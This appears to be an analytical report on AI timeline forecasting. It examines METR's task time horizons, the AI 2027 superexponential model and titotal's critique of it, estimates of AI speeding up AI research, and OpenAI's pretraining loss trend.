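Although the groups are small, people trying to build general AI gave early dates, much like futurists, while other AI researchers gave later ones. AI Impacts suggests this is because optimists are more likely to enter the field and to publish their predictions. This suggests the experts' dates are biased. AI Impacts considers such forecasts less reliable than many other kinds, but still potentially fairly informative.

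After the correction, every group but the last still tends to place AI about twenty years away. The same tendency appears in the 15 predictions whose dates had passed by 2012. This makes it hard to give a forecaster credit for a date that turns out well. Someone who always says "in twenty years" will be wrong saying it in 1965 and 1985 and may be right saying it in 2009, without having learned anything. Kurzweil at least had a calculation that others could check, and he has kept to 2029 as the year has come closer.

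### The proof nobody could date

Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose date nobody could predict. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day Lean's developers and users certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

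Even three months before the proof, experts had no warning of it. In August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis that had produced a related result. Under the hypothesis, all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of them. Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent. The mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis itself, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the problem as no closer to a solution than before. Maynard may well have been right about those approaches, but the proof came 102 days after Anthropic's announcement.

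That percentage is the closest thing to a trend a forecaster could have used. It had risen from about a third in 1974 to 41.6 percent, and at that pace it would have taken more than three centuries to reach 100. Even 100 percent would not have been a proof, because there could still be exceptions among the infinitely many zeros.

Without a trend, a forecaster can use the age of the problem. If 2012 was a random point in the time the problem stayed open, a problem already open for 153 years had a t/(153 + t) chance of being solved within the next t years. For the 14 years it took, the chance was about 8 percent. The same rule gives a 95 percent prediction interval from 4 years to about 6,000. That interval includes the correct answer but is too wide to be of much use, which supports Armstrong and Sotala's view that forecasts of insights need much wider margins.

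It is less clear that the proof came from insight. Alpöge says that it fills more than 250,000 pages, and KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted two days after the proof's release that nobody yet understood it. The proof may contain a few new ideas and much routine work, or it may depend mostly on a search too long for any person. If AI can replace insight with that kind of effort, the dates of discoveries could depend on the growth of computing, as Kurzweil would expect. But one success is not enough to estimate a rate of discovery. Armstrong and Sotala mentioned a second example in 2012, whether P equals NP in computer science, and it is still open even though the same AI systems are available to work on it.

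A forecaster might do better by predicting how many famous problems AI will solve in a year without saying which ones. That would not help much in forecasting human-level AI if human-level AI depends on one particular missing idea. Nobody can be sure that such an idea exists, or state it as precisely as Riemann's conjecture, which is precise enough for a computer to check a proof.

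## How are AI dates read from the length of tasks that models complete?

Kurzweil estimated AI's arrival from the price of computing, partly because no scale measured AI ability from trivial tasks to expert work. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such a scale, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and many recent forecasts of AI extend that trend. These forecasts replace Kurzweil's guess about the brain with a measurement of what models can do, but the forecaster still has to choose a growth rate, a curve and a threshold.

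### From timed tasks to a trend line

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. Sixty-six take a person seconds, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without a usable timing, the researchers estimated the length.

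They then had 13 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, try each task about eight times. For each model they fitted a curve for the chance p of completing a task that takes people a time t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to this, with a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent success and about 15 minutes at 80 percent.

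Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. The horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months.

A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour, which models usually finish several times faster. The even odds of success apply to such tasks overall, not to each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it completed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

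The people who set the times were also new to each problem. When contractors worked on real problems from METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task rated at a month on this scale might therefore take an experienced employee one to four days.

### The first dates and their intervals

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of human work, or 167 hours, as their threshold. They reasoned that an AI with this horizon could pick up the background knowledge a job needs, since a new employee often begins to be useful after about a month.

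The uncertainty intervals come from the bootstrap, a method that resamples the original data. A computer randomly draws task families (groups of similar tasks), allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits every horizon and the trend line to this sample, and repeats the whole process, including the draws, 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the resulting doubling times ran from 171 to 249 days.

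The interval for any single model's horizon was much wider. But a sample that happens to contain easy tasks raises all the models' horizons together, which moves the line up without making it much steeper. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any one horizon.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" forecasts when models will reach a one-month horizon, accounting for noise from the choice of models, the statistical settings and the human timings. Its central estimate is late 2029, with an 80 percent interval from late 2028 to early 2031. When the forecast uses only models from 2024 and 2025, half the probability falls in 2027 and early 2028. According to the paper, these intervals leave out most of the uncertainty, which is about whether growth will change and whether the tasks resemble real work.

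The date is far more sensitive to the growth rate than to the starting point. For example, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes and so needed eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at the past rate. If each doubling took twice as long, the wait would grow by 4.8 years, whereas it would grow by only 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long.

The same calculation can start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 7.4 doublings short of a month at 50 percent success and 9.4 short at 80 percent:

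| Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 249 days (slow end of the interval) | March 2030 | July 2031 |
| 212 days (all models since 2019) | June 2029 | August 2030 |
| 171 days (fast end of the interval) | August 2028 | July 2029 |
| 104 days (models from 2024 only) | April 2027 | October 2027 |

These dates are slightly early for the long-run trend because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the trend line. Using only recent models instead of all models makes the date more than two years earlier. That is a bigger change than moving from one end of the 95 percent interval for the doubling time to the other.

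Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent delays the forecast date by two doublings of task length. If models can complete a task half the time now, they should complete it 80 percent of the time 14 months later, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If task length doubles every 104 days instead of every seven months, the delay is under seven months. Requiring 99 percent success would delay the date further, but METR has too few tasks to measure by how much.

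### When the models outgrew the tasks

For a few months the faster trend looked doubtful. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025 and 185 days in 2024, so progress was faster than the long-run rate but had not jumped sharply.

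METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised its earlier measurements using 228 tasks. The number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though people had been timed on only five of those 31. The new doubling time for horizons was 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the speed-up came from the new tasks, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent.

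The best model in that revision, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, five doublings short of a month. At the three doubling times, models would reach a one-month horizon in July 2028, September 2027 or February 2027. The choice of starting year therefore moves the date by up to 17 months. The 95 percent interval for the model's horizon, from about 3 to 12 hours, is equivalent to nine months of progress at the middle rate, or about half as much.

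The tasks were quickly becoming too easy to measure the limits of new models. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. METR soon estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The model had completed 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, which left few tasks hard enough to find its limit.

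When a model can do most of the tasks, its horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the success curve. METR (2026) showed this in a note that March by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. That made its record strictly better, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

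Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. METR had just corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20 percent. Leaving out tasks that were publicly available online reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven hours, although its good scores on those tasks appeared genuine. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

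*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which has much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working month is about two doublings from 40 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is dated to September 2026, when the model was already in use, the trend reaches one month in spring 2027, about a year and a half before the first report's 80 percent interval begins.

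That interval was too narrow because the growth rate changed, a possibility raised in the paper. The 104-day doubling time, which the paper treated as less reliable, was much more accurate. Extended by 18 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives a horizon of 38 hours, while the 212-day doubling time gives six. This does not show that recent data is a better guide in general. The 104-day figure came from a single year of models, and in August 2025 it looked too optimistic, because it implied a horizon of nearly three hours when GPT-5 had just over two.

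### Does each doubling count equally?

Two analyses from late 2026 suggest that METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only four months of progress at the current rate. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. The published data are not enough to tell whether it did.

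Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the difficulty of tasks for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time they take people, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

In 2023 and 2024, models crossed the part of the scale where doublings are easier, so some of the growth in those years may have come from the scale itself. The scale can't explain why horizons kept growing as quickly afterward, when models had reached the part where each doubling is about equally hard.

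### The superexponential option in "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One appendix, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the job of an AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal reconstructed the forecast's equations from its text and code.

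The simpler of the appendix's two methods extends METR's 80 percent horizon from a starting value of 15 minutes in early 2025 to the threshold each forecaster chose for the superhuman coder. Jurkovic's threshold was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was ten years because he allowed more for the differences between METR's tasks and real jobs. The method then adds a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research.

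Both forecasters put about 40 percent probability on exponential growth and 40 percent on a superexponential curve, leaving the rest for slower growth. On the superexponential curve the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The waits are

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + 3.28 + … months.

Like the halving intervals in Bess's criticism of Kurzweil, these waits have a finite total. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each takes a fraction α less than the last, then n doublings take

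(T₀/α) × (1 − (1 − α)^n).

As n grows, the last term approaches zero and the total approaches T₀/α, which is 45 months here. Ten doublings take 29 months, twenty take 40 and thirty take 43. The infinitely many doublings after that all fit into the last two months, so the horizon becomes infinite in late 2028.

The starting horizon affects only how many doublings AI models need to reach Jurkovic's threshold, so it hardly affects the date on the superexponential curve. Suppose models in early 2025 could do only tasks that take 15 nanoseconds, rather than 15 minutes. That starting horizon is 60 billion times shorter, so they would need about 36 more doublings. These would add more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but 15 months on the superexponential curve.

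The table shows how long the model takes to reach each threshold, leaving out the allowances for speed, cost and faster research:

| Assumption | 1.5 months of work | Ten years of work | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates (15 minutes, 4.5 months, 10% shorter) | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| Starting horizon of 15 seconds | 37 months | 41 months | 45 months |
| Each doubling 5% shorter | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
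| Each doubling 15% shorter | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 59 months | 74 months | 90 months |
| Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months | never |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's. That separates their dates by more than two years on the exponential curve but by less than eight months on the superexponential one. Kurzweil defends his dates by arguing that a large error about what the event requires causes only a small delay, and that argument is built into this part of the model.

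### What titotal objected to

titotal's first objection was that the forecasters gave little reason for choosing this curve. They had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them than before. But if older models waited longer for release, real progress was slower than the release dates suggest, so the argument points the other way. They also argued that doublings get easier, since someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one. titotal doubted this, especially for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. Fithian's later result gives the forecasters no help within the range METR had measured, where the easy stretch comes early. It says nothing about projects lasting months.

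The forecasters' third argument was that horizons had recently grown faster. titotal replied that a recent speed-up could equally be a blip or a lasting move to a faster exponential. The forecasters' fourth argument, which they raised without fully endorsing, was that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. Kwa and colleagues had made the same point, and concluded that the long-run trend would have to be faster than exponential if such an AI ever arrived. This is a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually, but it doesn't show when that growth would begin or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the last.

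titotal also objected that the original model treated two numbers as certain, the starting horizon and the 10 percent reduction. The first hardly matters on the superexponential curve, as the table shows. The second matters a great deal, because it determines the date by which every threshold must fall. The forecasters did allow the first doubling to take anywhere from 2.5 to 9 months, with 80 percent probability, which moves the date of infinity from 25 to 90 months after the start. But a forecast that gives 40 percent probability to this curve also gives nearly that much to the superhuman coder arriving by then, whatever the threshold.

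The third objection was that the curves matched past data poorly. Once titotal added the allowance for faster research, the central superexponential curve did not fit METR's earlier measurements at all, and the central exponential curve fitted them only loosely. To show how weakly 11 data points constrain a forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers. Both passed close to all the points, but one reached infinity before 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

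The best-known graph of the forecast did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15 percent easier, but the model used 10 percent. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve less well. Lifland compared the graph with runs of the simulation and agreed that it was not representative of them.

The forecasters preferred their second method, which starts from the date when AI matches the best people on a set of machine-learning research problems. The appendix showed a curve fitted to scores on those problems, but titotal found that the code instead used a range of dates entered by each forecaster. Lifland said the curve had informed those ranges and agreed to make this clear. After the starting date, the second method extends the time horizon much as the first does, so it shares most of the first method's problems.

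### The replies

Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He accepted several points but disagreed about method. He agreed to drop the argument about release delays. His revised model, from June 2025, treated the 10 percent reduction as uncertain and gave somewhat later dates.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the dispute in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thought the critique was excellent in substance but unfair in tone, because it held a forecast to the standards of a physics model. He argued that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that nobody had offered a better attempt. He agreed that the forecasters should have been less certain about nearly all their numbers, and pointed out that greater uncertainty makes both much earlier and much later dates more likely. He reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the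 forecasters, had moved his median date from 2027 to 2028.

Mowshowitz accepted that the nanosecond experiment had exposed a flaw. He explained that the forecasters expected growth to speed up only after AI could handle tasks of several minutes, so the accelerating curve should not start any lower. This is a fair defense of the model's behavior at 15 minutes, but it doesn't solve the problem with very long tasks, because the curve still passes any threshold, however high, before its fixed date.

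He was also less troubled than titotal by the mismatch with past data, because the forecast's main claim was that the trend would bend. A bend can explain some of the mismatch, but a forecaster who expects one cannot use the old data to choose between different bends, and has to show the uncertainty that remains. Mowshowitz thought the mixture of exponential and superexponential curves showed this uncertainty, but it showed only part of it, because it included only one superexponential shape.

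### The forecasts against the models of 2026

The first test came in August 2025, when a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the graph in "AI 2027" showed the 80 percent horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, which the commenter considered strong evidence against the superexponential model. The graph was far too high, since even in February 2026 Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of only a little over an hour.

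The model was more accurate than its graph. Without the allowance for faster research, its central curves give about 90 minutes (exponential) and 100 minutes (superexponential) for February 2026. Both are somewhat high, but within the range of METR's alternative fits. After only two or three doublings, the curves were too close together to tell from one AI model's result which was more accurate.

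For September 2026, the same curves give 80 percent horizons of 4 and 7 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week, about 40 hours, is a 50 percent horizon. Its 80 percent horizon would be about 10 hours if it is a quarter as long, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was, or about 4 hours if it is a tenth as long, close to the ratio for Opus 4.6, so both curves remain possible. The long-run trend, which titotal advised using, would have given an hour and a half, which is clearly too low.

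The reported doubling time is modest evidence against steady acceleration. The 50 percent horizon had doubled about five times since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If each doubling had taken 10 percent less time than the last, the latest would have taken a little over 60 percent as long as the first. But the doubling time reported in November, 3.6 months (about 110 days), was slightly longer than the 89 days METR had found in January for models since 2024. A single change to a faster exponential fits these numbers at least as well as steady acceleration does, although the two doubling times come from different tasks.

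The forecast date for the superhuman coder still depends on the choice of curve. An 80 percent horizon of 4 to 10 hours in September 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months would reach Jurkovic's threshold in the first half or middle of 2028 and Lifland's in the first half of 2030. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the horizon would reach Jurkovic's threshold in late 2027 or early 2028 and Lifland's in autumn 2028. In the "AI 2027" story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. METR's trend would have to speed up sharply to reach even Jurkovic's lower threshold by then.

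A model might also reach either threshold without being able to do the job. METR's original tasks all have answers that a computer can check, but much of an AI researcher's work does not. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, and the models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kwa and colleagues had found in 2025 that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at about the same pace. If that also holds for judgment, the superhuman coder needs a few more doublings than the forecasters assumed, and each doubling delays the date by less than four months at the current rate. If judgment improves more slowly, forecasters cannot get the date from the time horizon on checkable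 tasks.

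## What happens to the dates when AI speeds up AI research?

To extend the time-horizon trend, a forecaster must assume a growth rate that either stays constant or changes in a fixed way. But AI models now do part of the research that produces better models, so the speed of progress depends partly on how capable AI already is, as in the first of Kurzweil's feedback loops. A small difference in how much AI helps with research can then determine whether progress slows down or keeps accelerating.

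### Fading, steady or runaway growth

Suppose each doubling of AI ability makes research s times as fast. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so suppose also that each doubling takes h times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes q = h/s times as long as the last. The accelerating curve behind "AI 2027" was the case q = 0.9, and the formula for its waits also works for other values of q. If the first doubling takes T₀, the first n take

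T₀ × (1 − q^n)/(1 − q),

or simply nT₀ when q is 1. For smooth growth, the same assumptions give dA/dt = cA^(1+k), where A is ability, c is a constant and k is log₂(s/h). This is a hyperbola when k is positive and an exponential when k is zero. When k is negative, growth keeps slowing.

The outcome therefore depends on whether s is larger than h. In computer chips, each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the last. If AI is similar, progress runs away only if each doubling of ability makes research more than 14 percent faster. With a first doubling that takes one year, the model gives these waits:

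| Ratio q | Kind of growth | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | runaway | 4.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.9 | runaway | 6.5 years | 8.8 years |
| 1.0 | steady | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.1 | fading | 16 years | 57 years |
| 1.2 | fading | 26 years | 187 years |

The model leaves out the people and computers that companies keep adding, which would sustain some progress even if AI's contribution faded. It also keeps q fixed. In practice a runaway would eventually slow down, because experiments need computers and take time.

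### Why the dates bunch early and trail off late

If a forecaster considers the five ratios equally likely, the uncertainty about the ratio is symmetrical, but the resulting dates for twenty doublings are far less so. The two earliest dates are within four years of each other, while the two latest are 130 years apart. The median wait is 20 years, but the average is 55. Raising q from 0.80 to 0.85 delays the event by a year and a half, while raising it from 1.15 to 1.20 delays it by 84 years. The distribution of dates therefore has an early peak, because many fast scenarios lead to nearly the same date, and a long tail of slow scenarios.

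With such a distribution, the most likely year comes well before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the title to mean that the event would probably happen by 2027.

Later milestones can also come close together. When q is 0.8, ability grows a thousandfold between the tenth doubling and the twentieth, which comes less than six months later. Someone could be uncertain by a decade about when runaway growth will begin and still be fairly sure that one milestone will follow another within months.

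The start of the speedup is hard to date, even afterward. Suppose research runs at a speed of 1 + u, where 1 is the speed of people working alone and u is what AI adds, and u doubles every five months. Total speed rises by only 15 percent in the 20 months that u takes to grow from 0.01 to 0.16, and then triples in the next 20 months. Ordinary variation in research could easily hide the initial rise.

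### What went into the forecasts of August 2026

After "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project built a new model that simulates how AI speeds up AI research. In the model, AI first takes over coding, then "research taste", the group's term for judging which experiments are worth running. The main early milestone is the "Automated Coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

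The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable such an AI must be. That method had the same weaknesses as the 2025 forecast, an uncertain threshold and a disputed curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

Their simplified version of the programming method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain is the speed multiple minus one, so it has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

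The present speed-up is the most uncertain of the three. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought the result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Employees in an April survey by Anthropic typically estimated a fourfold speed-up. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The gain in speed is 15 times as large at 4 as at 1.2 (3 versus 0.2), but the dates are only about 20 months apart.

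Each author then combined the methods with personal judgment, assuming that companies would develop AI as fast as they technically could:

| Automated Coder, forecast in August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

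These ranges have the shape the simple model predicts. Lifland puts 40 percent of the probability in the two and a half years before his median and another 40 percent in the four decades after it.

### The estimate that moved the dates

In November the group changed its forecast sharply because of an investigation at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team measured progress with an index that combines scores on many tests, most of which have clear answers. A Chinese news report, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), says the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterward, which is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

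METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. That is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The 1.9 estimate is also less certain than its interval suggests, since other ways of analyzing the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4.

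If the overall pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each normally contributes half, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' work. Cotra assumes both matter equally, so the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of the speed of the work. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, the work must then go four to nine times as fast, and she raises this to about tenfold because the easier ideas run out sooner.

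Anthropic employees' informal reports of a 12-fold speed-up fit this estimate. But in August Kokotajlo had estimated a twofold speed-up for coding alone. At his doubling time, going from a twofold to a tenfold speed-up would take about 16 months, and less than three months had passed. One of the estimates is probably far off, or the two describe quite different kinds of work.

### The dates in the November update

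Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a harder milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They estimated its date in six ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
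| Extend the speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

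All the authors now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. The two milestones are close together, as one would expect with runaway growth.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of them use data from one company over about a year, including employees' estimates of their own speed, which may be too high. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The February date therefore relies on a small and extreme share of the runs of a model that the new estimate has cast doubt on. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the predicted dates later.

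### Do the revisions fit the intervals?

Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 at the start of the year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and the August forecast moved it to November 2027, a total shift of two years in under eight months. Good evidence should move an uncertain forecast a long way, so large revisions do not prove that a forecaster's intervals are too narrow.

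If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance, the chance that they will later raise it to 50 percent or more is at most 40 percent. If such rises were more common, the event would follow at least half of them, and its overall chance would be above 20 percent. Lifland's August figures imply very roughly a 20 percent chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, and so a lower chance of the superhuman researcher. If that lower chance was 10 percent, a rise to "likely" should have happened at most one time in five. The rise was a surprise, but well within what wide intervals allow.

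The research speed-up is a harder test for Kokotajlo's model, which gave the result a 4 percent chance. If a reader had given equal odds to this model and a less confident one that gave the result a 20 percent chance, the reader should now favor the less confident model by five to one. This assumes that the 1.7 figure is correct. If progress at Anthropic has sped up by only 30 percent, near the low end of what METR considers plausible, AI's contribution would be a factor of less than 1.3, and Kokotajlo's model may have done reasonably well.

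All three changes in 2026 made the dates earlier, but three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. In 2025, most of the changes had made the dates later. The group's comparison with its own story, "AI 2027", also reversed. In August it judged that progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story, and in November that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the story.

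Some readers of METR's work doubt that AI caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold acceleration in 2024. The thread of short posts began that year and now covers the METR study. OpenAI's acceleration came with reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems step by step, and coding agents were then too weak to explain it. Anthropic may have had the same one-time change a year later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. In either case progress has sped up, but a one-time gain is no reason to expect further acceleration.

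### Nine fast months at OpenAI

Later in November, OpenAI published another sign of acceleration. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is the loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each word or word fragment in a test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better prediction.

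OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct next fragment of code rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for that later model.

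Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the published losses, leaving out an unreleased model. In the best fit, the lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

The second line covers only about nine months. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a growth rate estimated from nine months has about twice the standard error of one estimated from the three years before. This larger error is unlikely to account for a sevenfold difference, so OpenAI's loss probably did start falling faster. It is much less clear how long the faster decline will last.

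Progress was also uneven during the slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the earlier improvement must therefore have come between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If we date GPT-3.5 to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, loss fell at more than 0.2 a year over those few months, faster than in 2026. A forecast that extended that rate would have been badly wrong by 2025.

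gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation for the new fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. If so, the fast months include delayed progress and the slow years are missing it, and the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line.

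The date depends heavily on which trend line is extended. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI had reached 0.76 by September 2026, the recent rate would bring loss down to 0.69 around the end of February 2027. The average rate since GPT-4 gives spring 2028, and the rate before February 2026 gives late 2029. The unreleased model has an even lower loss, so the earliest date may be the most accurate for this threshold. The three dates would be further apart for a lower threshold.

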